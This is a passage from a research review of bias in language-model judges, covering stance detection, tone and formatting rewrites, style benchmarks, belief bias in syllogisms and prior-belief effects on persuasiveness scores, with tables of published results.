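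There may be little room left for improvement on such data. The dataset's paper, *Mawqif-XT* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026), reports that all three annotators agreed on the stance of only 63% of the tweets. About two thirds of the disagreements were over whether a tweet took a side at all.

Sarcasm still causes errors, but large models seem to handle it better than small ones. In the competition, many people expressed opposition through mock congratulations or religious blessings, and small models trained on sentiment labels often classified these as support. Large models given explicit guidelines did better. The organizers reviewed the errors but didn't count them systematically, so there is no error rate for sarcasm. However, in a 2024 benchmark described in *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), eleven LLMs were worse at detecting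 sarcasm than smaller models trained for the task.

A model can also recognize sarcasm and still get the stance wrong. *Zero-shot Tweet-Level Stance Detection Enhanced by External Knowledge and Reflective Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that did this with a tweet mocking Trump. The right answer was neutral, because the writer didn't support Kamala Harris either. *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models* (Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that people often reveal support for one politician by attacking a rival, but an attack doesn't always imply that support.

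### What they still get wrong

Systems still struggle with texts that take no side. The competition's main score ignored the "neither" label. On women driving, the winning system's average F1 was 0.899 over the two labels that take a side and 0.665 over all three, which implies an F1 of about 0.20 for "neither" (3 × 0.665 − 2 × 0.899). This figure is rough because there were 34 such tweets. On the other two topics, the best system's scores imply about 0.76 for "neither". Albalawi and colleagues think the scoring rule encouraged systems to guess a side, and they found news headlines and factual reports among the texts that systems wrongly labeled as taking one.

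Another persistent problem is implicit stance, where the writer never states a position or never names the target. A tweet against electric cars might only complain about the power grid. Niu and Zhang (2026), in *SICI*, studied such cases in GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. They had GPT-4o-mini rate each text from 0 to 4 on seven kinds of difficulty, for example whether it names the target, whether it is indirect or sarcastic, and whether its sentiment differs from its stance. The ratings combine into an index from 0 to 1:

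SICI = 0.65 × (mean rating / 4) + 0.35 × (highest rating / 4)

The second term is there because a single severe difficulty can cause an error. On texts that took a side, accuracy fell from 75.5% at low values of the index to 60.5% at intermediate values and 32.3% at high ones.

Accuracy on the SemEval tweets depended more on how visible the target was than on whether sentiment matched stance. It was about 91% when the text named the target directly and 61% when the target was hardest to see. The rating for sentiment mismatch was a much noisier predictor, and leaving it out slightly improved the index. The density of negation words had almost no relation to accuracy (a correlation of −0.02). That is mildly reassuring, but counting negation words doesn't test whether a model handles a double negative correctly.

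On easier texts, the models' typical error was to answer "against" too often, which fits the idea that they mistake critical wording for opposition. On the hardest texts, they answered "neither" too often. GPT-4o made the first error less often than GPT-4o-mini but the second more often. In one band of hard texts, it answered "neither" 84% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-4o-mini. Niu and Zhang also tried 15 ways of improving the answers on 187 hard tweets, including step-by-step methods, Wikipedia searches and debates between agents. None beat the plain prompt, which scored 58.3%. A standard debate scored 47.1%.

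All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the competition results suggest that newer ones would do better. But a model can label a text correctly without understanding it. *StanceFlip* (2026) tests whether models can predict when someone in a conversation will change position and what triggers the change. On cases with sarcasm or visual metaphors, GPT-4o scored about 55% at predicting the change but did much worse at finding the trigger.

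It is less clear whether quotation still misleads current models. Albalawi and colleagues don't list it among the competition's main failures, but nobody there tested it separately.

### Political slant and other false cues

A model might also classify one political side's stances more accurately than the other's. Ng, Cruickshank and Lee (2024), in *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance*, compared GPT-3.5 and seven open models on left-leaning and right-leaning stances. They found clear gaps, with most models doing better on left-leaning stances in SemEval but on right-leaning ones in tweets about the 2016 US election. Asking a model to consider the text's political bias first did not remove the gaps.

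The SemEval comparison also confounds political leaning with support or opposition, because the study defined every right-leaning stance as "against" something and every left-leaning one as "for" something. A model that recognized support better than opposition would therefore appear to classify left-leaning stances more accurately.

More recent evidence is limited. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6 27B both reached a macro F1 of 0.81 on documents about policy issues. Precision (the share of a classifier's answers that are correct) ranged from 69% on law and order to 85% on environmental protection. The variation could reflect a political slant, or some issues may be harder to classify.

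Features unrelated to emotion can also mislead models. Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025), in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, tested GPT-3.5 and four small open models on posts that differed in dialect and readability. They measured whether a model recognized true "favour" posts, for example, more often in one group than another. The models tended to associate simple writing with support for marijuana and African American English with opposition to Trump, although the dialect effects were small.

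### Misreading a position and rewarding it

When a judge gives a low score to an angry argument for the lower limit, it may have misread the argument as opposing that limit. It may also have identified the position correctly and lowered the score because of the angry tone or because it disagrees with the conclusion. Stance benchmarks test only for misreading, since they check a stance label and not a quality score, so testing the other explanations needs a different kind of experiment. None of the studies above measures both stance detection and quality scoring in the same model.

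Misreading is probably a smaller problem for essays than for tweets. The tweets in the Arabic test averaged 16 to 27 words, depending on the topic. An essay usually names its target and states its position outright, and Niu and Zhang's models did best on texts that do both. But a model that identifies positions almost perfectly could still score essays higher for taking certain positions, so a high score on a stance benchmark is weak evidence that the model would be a fair judge.

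To test whether angry arguments score lower because the model misreads their stance, an experimenter could give a model calm and angry versions of the same arguments, asking for the stance in one conversation and a quality score in another. Suppose the calm versions average 7 out of 10, the angry ones average 5.5, and the model misreads the stance of half the angry ones. If the angry versions it reads correctly still average 7 and the others average 4, misreading would explain the whole drop. If both halves average 5.5, misreading would explain none of it.

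This would not be conclusive, because a model that can identify the stance when asked may not do so while scoring. The arguments it misreads may also be more poorly written, so the experimenter should compare each angry version with its calm original.

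## Experiments that change the wording and keep the content

A direct way to test whether tone affects a judge is to rewrite a text in another tone and have the judge score both versions. The topic and the reasons stay the same, so they can't explain a difference in the score. In these experiments, current judges respond strongly to emotional language and often to formatting. They also usually detect broken reasoning, so they aren't responding only to the surface. It is harder to tell how much of the response to tone is a mistake, because many rewrites change more than the tone.

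### Rewriting, checking and comparing

Most of the experiments follow the same steps:

1. Take a text, or a pair of answers of which one is better.
2. Have a language model rewrite a text so that only one feature changes, such as its mood.
3. Ask people whether the claims and reasons survived.
4. Have the judge mark the original and the rewrite, and compare the results.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), which also traces these biases in judges' internal activations, puts the requirement as an equation. If x is the text, T a rewrite that keeps its facts and logic, and s the score, an unbiased judge satisfies

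E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)]

where E stands for the average. One score isn't enough, because a judge may give the same text a different score on a second try.

The equation only works if T keeps the content. A model can easily write thousands of rewrites, but people have to check them one by one, so researchers tend to check a small sample or rely on the instructions in the rewriting prompt.

The result also depends on which answer gets the new feature. Suppose a judge favors citations, and the experimenter adds a fake one to the better of two answers. The judge still picks the better answer, now for a bad reason, and looks accurate. To reveal the bias, the experimenter has to add the fake citation to the worse answer. If the judge penalizes citations, the fake one has to go in the better answer instead.

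### CALM's tests of tone, citations and broken reasoning

Much of the method comes from CALM (Comprehensive Assessment of Language Model Judge Biases), the 2024 benchmark in which Ye and colleagues tested six judges for twelve biases. Three of its tests bear most directly on tone and substance:

- Sentiment: GPT-4-Turbo rewrites an answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful.
- Authority: GPT-4-Turbo adds an invented book reference, web address or quotation.
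- Fallacy oversight: GPT-4-Turbo breaks the reasoning but keeps the final result. Here the judge should react.

CALM's main measure is the robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same after the change. On sentiment, it was 0.80 for GPT-3.5 and between 0.65 and 0.70 for the other five judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Emotional rewrites therefore changed about a third of those five judges' verdicts. The judges were generally less likely to choose the emotional answer, with fear having the largest effect and cheerfulness the smallest. They did much better on flawed reasoning, with scores from 0.92 to 0.99.

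The robustness rate can exaggerate a bias, because verdicts also change by chance. GPT-4-Turbo kept 84.6% of its verdicts with fake citations, but it kept only 85.6% on the same dataset when Ye and colleagues sent it the same prompts again, so the citations may have made almost no difference.

### The same tests on judges from 2026

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, repeated nine of CALM's twelve bias tests in October 2026. They subtracted the chance changes:

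excess = consistency rate − robustness rate

The consistency rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the judge gets an identical prompt twice. Suppose a fake citation changes 20 of a judge's 100 verdicts, and chance reverses one verdict in ten, so the consistency rate is 0.90. Chance turns 2 of the 20 back and changes 8 of the other 80, so 26 verdicts change in total and 74 stay the same. Subtracting 0.74 from the consistency rate gives 0.16, or 16 verdicts per 100, which slightly understates the bias because the citation changed 20.

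Lukassen and colleagues also repaired some faults in CALM's data. The released files always show the better answer first, which makes a judge that favours the first answer look accurate, and most of the fake citations seem to belong to other questions. They shuffled the answers, generated new citations, and added tests with citations and padding on the better answer as well as the worse one.

They gave the tests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which CALM had also tested, and to five models from 2026. The table shows the excess per 100 verdicts. The last column instead shows the number of broken arguments that the judge failed to react to.

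| Judge | Emotional tone | Fake citation on better answer | Fake citation on worse answer | Padding on better answer | Broken reasoning missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17 | 7 | 13 | 7 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 14 | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 38 | 29 | 32 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29 | 31 | 14 | 14 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31 | 35 | 9 | 13 | 10 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 35 | 29 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
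| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35 | 26 | 12 | 17 | 2 |

The figures for tone average over rewrites of both answers, so they understate how much tone can matter. Rewriting the worse answer in an emotional tone changes almost nothing, because the judge would have rejected it anyway. When the better answer is rewritten this way, the median 2026 judge's rate of picking it falls from 97% to 30%, and GPT-6.1 Sol's falls from 94% to 18%. Angry rewrites of the better answer change 80% of the median judge's verdicts, and cheerful ones change 44%.

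The same judges caught at least nine in ten of the broken arguments. A judge can evidently follow the reasoning well enough to notice a gap and still reject a sound answer written in an upset tone.

LLM judges' reaction to citations has reversed since 2024. CALM's judges tended to favor answers with fake references, but of these seven judges only GPT-3.5 Turbo still does. The median 2026 judge's accuracy rises from 67% to 89% when the worse answer has a fake citation and falls to 31% when the better answer has one. A test that added fake citations only to the worse answers would have shown an improvement. Some of the fake references are implausible, so the judges may be right to penalize answers that include them. Testing this properly would require real citations.

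### What else an emotional rewrite changes

The fall from 97% to 30% can't show that tone overwhelms substance, because both answers in this part of CALM's data are correct and complete. GPT-4-Turbo was instructed to make the worse one less clear and less coherent.

One question is about the price of a pen. Both answers reach $1 by the same reasoning, but the better one uses three plain sentences, while the worse one uses "slash" for halving the book's price and ends with "dude". The first answer is better only because it is clearer, and rewriting it in an anguished tone probably removes much of that advantage. A judge that then prefers the slangy answer hasn't chosen worse reasoning.

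The judges penalised emotional prose in answers to maths and science questions, often more than slang or needlessly formal wording. This may be reasonable, since such answers don't need emotion. Judges might penalise anger less in an argument about road deaths, but CALM's tests don't include arguments of that kind. The judges' instructions, like the MT-Bench prompt, don't tell them to disregard tone.

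The judges mostly changed their verdicts on the same rewrites. When tone changed one 2026 judge's verdict on a prompt, it also changed another's 81% of the time, compared with 10% when the first judge's verdict stayed the same. The models may all penalize certain emotional phrases, or some rewrites may be much worse to read. Lukassen and colleagues note that only human judgments of the same items could distinguish between these explanations.

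### Judges that return a probability

Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. Most are LLMs with extra training. The median 2026 LLM judge costs 37 times as much per verdict as these models do.

Emotional tone was the strongest bias here too. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered the typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The order of the answers also biased all eight models, though it hardly affects LLM judges from 2026. The extra training, or the way the models are asked, seems able to add a bias. When the prompt included a claim that most people preferred the worse answer, Qwen3.8 27B changed 6 verdicts per 100 beyond chance, while two decision models built on it changed 26 and 27.

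The probabilities also show changes that are too small to alter the verdict. For example, a model might give an answer a 90% chance of being the better one when its tone is calm and 70% when it is angry, and so pick it both times. On 19 to 24% of prompts in the tests of tone, citations, order and claimed majorities, the typical model kept its verdict but its probability moved by more than 10 percentage points. These shifts hardly matter to someone who only wants to know which answer won, but they would matter to a developer who used the probability as a training reward.

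Most of the irrelevant features mainly changed verdicts that were already uncertain. In most tests, 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 changed, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. A low probability is therefore a useful warning. But a change of tone or a fake citation on the better answer could reverse even confident verdicts, so the warning is unreliable for the changes most relevant to this report.

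### Research ideas in fifteen versions

CALM mostly compares pairs of short answers. SciStyleBench, which Ji and colleagues released in August 2026, has judges score longer texts that make a case for something. It takes 600 research ideas from papers at two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the variants of each:

| Type | Versions |
|---|---|
| References | Original text, paraphrase, plain version without rhetoric |
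| Style only | Verbose, visionary, overconfident, stressing novelty, stressing applications |
| Substance | Hollow (support removed), flawed (faulty logic), enriched (substance added) |
| Mixed | Hollow but visionary and novel-sounding; flawed but confident; enriched and verbose; hype of three kinds at once |

The judges scored each version on novelty, feasibility, significance, rigor and clarity. They did this once without any literature, once with a fixed set of papers from the field, and once with papers retrieved for that idea.

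There are three measures. The Style Bias Index compares a restyled version with a paraphrase, using the plain version as a reference:

style bias = average of |(restyled − plain) − (paraphrase − plain)|

The plain score cancels out, so the index is the average absolute gap between the scores of the restyled version and the paraphrase. If the paraphrase gets 7, the gap is 1 whether the verbose version gets 8 or 6, so the index shows how much the score changes but not in which direction. It also counts random variation as style bias because, unlike the excess, it has no correction for chance.

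The Substance Recognition Rate is the share of pairs, such as the plain idea and the hollow one, in which the version with more substance gets the higher score. The Adversarial Win Rate is the share of conflict-test pairs in which a strong idea in plain language outscores a weak idea in persuasive language.

Averaged over the three settings, four general models scored 0.566 on style bias, 0.504 on substance recognition and 0.554 on the adversarial win rate. Because a tie counts as a failure, a substance recognition rate of 0.504 doesn't necessarily mean the judges were guessing. A judge that scores the stronger version higher in 50 of 100 pairs, ties 45 and gets 5 the wrong way round has a rate of 0.50, though it is right in 50 of the 55 pairs it scored differently. A judge that guessed and never gave ties would also get about 0.50, and the published rates don't distinguish between the two.

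The average also hides large differences between the four judges. Here is each judge's average over the three settings, followed by its result with the style extractor described below.

| Judge | Style bias (lower is better) | Substance recognition | Adversarial win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.64 → 0.38 | 0.80 → 0.89 | 0.90 → 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 → 0.62 | 0.14 → 0.57 | 0.12 → 0.94 |
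| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.28 → 0.51 | 0.46 → 0.88 | 0.57 → 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 → 0.49 | 0.62 → 0.69 | 0.63 → 0.83 |
| Average | 0.566 → 0.501 | 0.504 → 0.759 | 0.554 → 0.899 |

Llama 3.1 8B, an old and small model, lowers the averages. Without it, substance recognition averages about 0.62 and the adversarial win rate 0.70. The smallest Qwen model unexpectedly beats the much larger one on both measures, possibly because the larger model gives more ties. Providing literature didn't reliably help either. DeepSeek-V3.2's substance recognition fell from 0.76 with no literature to 0.40 with papers retrieved for the idea.

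Ji and colleagues also tested two models trained for scientific reviewing. One of them, OpenReviewer, is the model mentioned earlier that hardly reacted to style and not at all to substance. On the fixed set of papers, its style bias was 0.078 and its scores on the other two measures were exactly 0, probably because it gave nearly every version the same score.

### Did the ideas survive the rewriting?

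Two annotators compared a sample of the rewrites with their sources (320 pairs in the paper's text, 240 in its table). They judged that about 93% kept the scientific substance and about 90% were equally good. Both rates were lowest for the version with three kinds of hype, at 87.5% and 82.5%. The annotators therefore saw a difference in quality in roughly one in six of those pairs, where a judge may have been right to score the two versions differently.

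Some of the style bias is also legitimate because the judges had to rate clarity, and verbose or grandiose writing can be less clear. Clarity scores shifted most, by 1.185 points. The 0.702-point shift in feasibility is harder to justify, because an experiment's feasibility doesn't depend on how visionary its description sounds.

Restyling the ideas had a moderate effect on which ones were selected. It changed 4.6% of a top-five list and 15.9% of a top-thirty list, which is enough to push some good proposals off.

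All six judges are open-weight models, and none is from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. The results therefore describe these six judges and may understate how well the best ones perform.

### A warning label for style

The style extractor is a small model that reads an idea before the judge does. It writes notes for the judge on the text's style, how far that style departs from neutral writing, and what not to reward, but it doesn't score or rewrite the text. For a verbose text, the notes might describe the extra length as only elaboration. Ji and colleagues trained the extractor on 2,000 pairs, without changing the judge, so that its notes would lead the judge to the same scores as ideal notes would.

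As the table shows, the extractor mostly helps judges recognize substance. Average style bias fell only from 0.566 to 0.501, and it rose for Qwen3.5 27B and DeepSeek-V3.2, the two judges that started with the least bias. The extractor may have learned to recognize the benchmark's kinds of rewrites, so it would be useful to test it on human-written hype.

Asking judges to consider the influence of style before scoring did little, with averages of 0.581, 0.551 and 0.571. When a large LLM wrote the notes instead of the trained extractor, the adversarial win rate rose to 0.853, but style bias rose to 0.999. In an extreme case, Qwen3.5 4B won every adversarial comparison with these notes, while its substance recognition fell from 0.80 to 0.50. It had apparently started to mark down anything that came with a warning, which counters hype without improving how it judges the idea.

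### Headings, lists and bold type

Formatting is easier to isolate than tone because it can change while the words stay the same. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges* (not the study by Liu and colleagues with the same main title), used 50 questions, each with two answers that had the same content. One answer used markdown headings, lists and bold type, and the other was plain prose. Five judges compared each pair in both orders and could declare a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose.

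| Judge | Formatting bias | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

If there were no ties, +0.76 would mean that Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the markdown version 88% of the time.

Readers may like headings too, so Soumik and a volunteer judged 30 of the pairs without knowing which side would have the markdown. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four judges between 73% and 97%. The two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about what guessing would produce. The evidence is weak because there were only two raters, one of them the author, but it doesn't suggest that the judges' choices reflected a strong human preference.

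The second column comes from pairs where the longer answer is mostly filler. Three judges preferred the longer answer when Soumik counted the actual lengths. The first version of the paper had reported that all the judges preferred concise answers, because it wrongly assumed that the expanded answer was always in the same slot. In 16 of the 50 pairs, it was in the other slot. When the shorter answer was a cut-off copy of a complete one, every judge picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so the judges can detect missing content even if some also prefer padded answers.

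*Auditing the Judge*, a preprint of November 2026 from researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University, starts from disagreements with people instead of a list of suspected biases. The team collected 1,830 cases in which people unanimously disagreed with a judge, and looked for features that could explain them. Then they took cases where people and judges agreed, added one of these features, and counted how often the verdict reversed. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, the average reversal rates were:

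| Feature | Verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive lists | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

The article's subheading gives 28.6% as the mean for all five features, but that is the rate for lists alone, and the mean is about 16%. The two highest rates probably don't reflect style alone, because turning an answer into a comprehensive list or making it focus on implementation may also add content.

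### Which corrections help

Soumik also compared nine methods of running a judge, one of them a plain prompt, on 400 chatbot comparisons with human labels. The best method gave the judge a rubric, had it reason step by step, and ran it twice with the order of the answers swapped, counting the result as a tie if the two verdicts differed. This raised agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4, from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 65.0% to 69.5% for Llama. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised Claude's agreement to 65.2%, and swapping alone raised Flash's to 68.2%. No method clearly improved Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o.

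But better agreement with people didn't mean less formatting bias. The combined method left Gemini 2.5 Pro at +0.74 and raised Claude from +0.68 to +0.73. Step-by-step reasoning lowered Gemini to +0.60 and Claude to +0.49, which are still strong preferences.

Soumik also ran a kind of conflict test with 200 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. With the plain prompt, the judges chose correctly in 67% to 84% of pairs. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87%. Swapping the order of the answers lowered every judge's accuracy, by 11 points for GPT-4o, because it turned correct verdicts into ties.

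The correction in *Auditing the Judge* needs no new training. It estimates how much each feature influences the judge and subtracts that influence afterwards. According to EconoTimes, this undid about 32% of the preference shifts, so the correction, like the other methods, only partly solves the problem.

### Is emotional tone a weak influence?

Tone has the strongest effect in the tests by Lukassen and colleagues. The median excess for the 2026 judges is 35 for tone, 29 for adding a fake citation to the better answer and 14 for padding the better answer. The comparison is imperfect because the tone and padding tests use maths and science answers, while the citation tests use everyday chatbot questions. The figure for tone also includes the effect of any loss of clarity. Still, these results give little support to the idea that judges mostly ignore emotion.

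Those tests didn't include formatting, and no study here measures emotion and formatting on the same texts with clean rewrites. *Auditing the Judge* found that lists had nearly twice the effect of a professional tone, but a professional tone isn't an emotional one. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests authority, confidence, formatting and sentiment, with 500 items each. For the first three, a model improves the presentation of wrong answers and worsens that of correct ones, which is a good test of whether judges favour presentation or correctness. But the paper tests formatting on maths problems, sentiment on science questions, and authority and confidence on questions about common misconceptions, so differences between features could be due to the tasks.

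The effect of confidence is the hardest to determine. SciStyleBench has an overconfident version of every idea, but its main results average that version with four other styles, so those results don't isolate its effect. The smaller judges in Chen and colleagues' study rarely reacted when an edit deleted a hedge. This suggests that confidence influences them weakly, although they should have reacted to those edits. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests twelve biases, including assertiveness, authority and sentiment, and found that even Claude 3.7 Sonnet was highly susceptible to several of the twelve.

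Whether an effect raises or lowers scores may matter more than its rank. Judges usually score text higher for headings and lists and lower for an emotional tone. Formatting can therefore lift a weak text above a better one, and writers can add it deliberately to raise their scores. An emotional tone mainly hurts the writer who uses it, so a good argument written angrily may lose to a worse one written calmly.

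### Whether newer judges resist better

Answer order affects the 2026 judges less than it affected older ones. Swapping the two answers changed 37 verdicts per 100 beyond chance for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but at most 6 for the 2026 judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo also rewarded padding, while the 2026 judges penalize it, sometimes so strongly that they reject the better answer.

Judges have not made similar progress on tone. GPT-4o had a robustness rate of 0.70 on sentiment in CALM and 0.69 in the 2026 rerun, so the test gives stable results. The median for the 2026 judges is 0.65. Most of these judges are their makers' mid-sized or smaller models, and the flagships might do better.

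Studies can also disagree about the same judge. Soumik found GPT-4o almost neutral on formatting, but in *Auditing the Judge* a list format reversed 39.4% of its verdicts. This may be partly because opposite preferences cancel out in Soumik's score, while a count of reversals would include both. GPT-4o favoured markdown for factual questions (+0.40) and prose for creative writing (−0.45), which average to almost zero.

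Something similar happened with the order of the answers. Soumik measured almost no order effect for GPT-4o, using pairs of identical answers and letting the judge declare a tie. Lukassen and colleagues used different answers and made the judge choose one.

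## Experiments that change the conclusion and keep the writing

A judge that ignored tone could still be unfair if it gave higher scores to conclusions it agreed with. To test for this, researchers change the conclusion and keep the writing as similar as they can. Beliefs almost never mislead the best recent models on simple logic problems. But when judges rate how persuasive a text is, they favour conclusions they believe, typically by one or two points on a seven-point scale. Most of the evidence for this preference comes from small or older models, and some of the preference may be reasonable.

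### Logic problems with unbelievable conclusions

A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Only the form matters, so an experimenter can change the subject without changing the right answer. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give these examples:

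| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. So robins have feathers. | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. So whales walk. |
| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. So mice are insects. |

The whale argument is valid, because if all mammals did walk, whales would too. The rose argument is invalid even though every sentence in it is true. It has the same form as the mouse argument, where the fault is easier to see. A reasoner with belief bias judges both arguments by whether their conclusions are believable, and so rejects the whale argument and accepts the rose argument.

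People often judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion. In a 1983 experiment by the psychologist Jonathan Evans and co-workers, participants wrongly accepted invalid syllogisms about 90% of the time if the conclusion was believable, as Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues recount in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022). Lampinen's team gave new syllogisms to people and to early models such as Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. Both groups showed the same bias, mostly by accepting invalid arguments for believable conclusions. When the conclusion was unbelievable, validity had more effect on the answers of most people and models.

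Believability made little difference on an easier task. The models completed sentences like "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", and they usually gave the logical answer. The bias may therefore be worst where the reasoning is hard to check, which is also where people most want a judge's help.

### What newer models do

Poddar and colleagues tested 14 newer models on 160 syllogisms, using this measure:

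belief bias = accuracy when logic and belief agree − accuracy when they conflict

The four best models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.6) were at least 99% accurate overall and had a bias of less than 2 points. The average bias across all 14 models was 10.8 points. Llama 3.3 70B, which did comparatively well as a judge of arguments, had a bias of 31.6 points.

However, the larger figures are misleading. Half of the syllogisms use nonsense words ("All blargs are zimons"), and the study counts their conclusions as unbelievable. As a result, 64 of the 82 problems where logic and belief "agree" are invalid, while 58 of the 78 where they "conflict" are valid. A model that ignored believability and rejected every syllogism would get 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, which would count as a belief bias of 52 points.

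The last column below estimates the bias each model would show if its answers depended only on validity, given how often it accepts valid and invalid syllogisms overall.

| Model | Valid ones accepted | Invalid ones accepted | Reported bias | Expected without belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 0% | +1.4 | +1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 9% | +31.6 | +23 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 43% | 0% | +28.0 | +30 |
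| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 54% | −13.7 | −25 |

Most of Llama's bias comes from a tendency to reject arguments, and the Qwen model's bias disappears. Gemma 3 27B seemed to have the opposite of belief bias, but it probably has about 11 points of the ordinary kind. The result for the four best models still holds because they made hardly any errors.

*BIS Reasoning 1.0* (Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,000 Japanese syllogisms, all valid but with unbelievable conclusions. GPT-5-mini accepted 99.7% of them as valid, GPT-4o 79.5% and Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024, only 7.2%. A weakness of this test is that a model that always said yes would score 100%. Comparing the same model at different reasoning settings is more informative. GPT-5-nano scored 98.8% at its medium setting and 69.2% at its lowest. On about 300 syllogisms from an older dataset, its score fell from 91.3% to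 73.1%. Reasoning before answering seems to help some models a lot, although Qwen3 32B scored over 99% on the new test with or without it.

Policy arguments are more often about what people must or may do. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) tested inferences about obligation and permission, some with premises that offend common sense, such as "It is not obligatory to care for your children". GPT-4o got 94% right when the content fitted common sense and 72% when it didn't. The paper reports the reverse for a smaller model, Phi-4 (76% and 88%), but the two figures seem to be swapped. The test had 200 problems that fitted common sense and 220 that didn't, and Phi-4's exact percentages give whole numbers of problems only if they are switched. If so, all five models did better when the content fitted common sense. The pattern was mixed on the study's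 syllogisms about obligations.

SemEval, the competition series that produced the stance-detection tweets, used a better measure in its 2026 round. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) explains that this measure, the "content effect", compares plausible with implausible problems while balancing the numbers of valid and invalid ones, so a tendency to answer "invalid" doesn't count as belief bias. The task's organizers wrote that nobody had yet fully solved the content effect, but an entry by Fu, He and colleagues (2026) got a perfect score on the main English task. It used a program and an LLM to translate each syllogism into its abstract form, then looked the form up in a table of the 24 valid ones.

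That works because a syllogism's form settles whether it is valid. No such table exists for arguments about Mill Road, where the strength of a reason depends on facts about brakes and buses. Even in logic problems, beliefs have more influence when models have to revise a conclusion in the light of new evidence. *DERELAB* (2026) found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type, though extended thinking suppressed it in Qwen3 32B. (*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) looks for the cause of content effects inside the models.)

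### Adding the word "not"

Testing a judge on ordinary arguments is harder because reversing the conclusion also means changing the reasons. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, avoid this problem by using claims with no reasons at all. They asked judges to rate how persuasive a one-sentence claim was, from 1 to 7, and then asked again with the claim negated:

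| Claim | Human raters | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19. | 1 | 1 |
| Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19. | 1 | 6 |

People gave both sentences the lowest score because neither offers any support. The judge explained its score of 6 by citing the second sentence's "reliance on evidence and scientific consensus", but that sentence contains no evidence.

The claims come from ConvinceQA, Zahraei and colleagues' dataset of 27,756 arguments about 1,263 claims, or about 22 per claim. Of the claims, 473 are subjective, 442 are misinformation and 348 are harmful. The arguments take both sides and vary in strength, so the dataset also allows conflict tests. In these, a bare assertion that matched a judge's stance could score a 6 or 7 while a well-made argument for the other side scored a 1 or 2.

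All 15 models that they tested scored the negated version higher on average when the original claim was harmful or false. The project's website lists the average gap on harmful claims for 12 of them, including two training stages of the same model:

| Model | Gap in points |
|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | 2.56 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 2.51 |
| Tulu 3 8B (after DPO) | 2.44 |
| Tulu 3 8B (after SFT) | 1.97 |
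| Gemma 2 9B | 1.86 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.68 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.57 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.51 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.05 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.78 |

The headline figure of 3.4 points is for Tulu 3 on misinformation. The bleach example's gap of 5 points is therefore larger than the typical result, but even a 2-point gap is a third of the distance between the lowest and highest scores.

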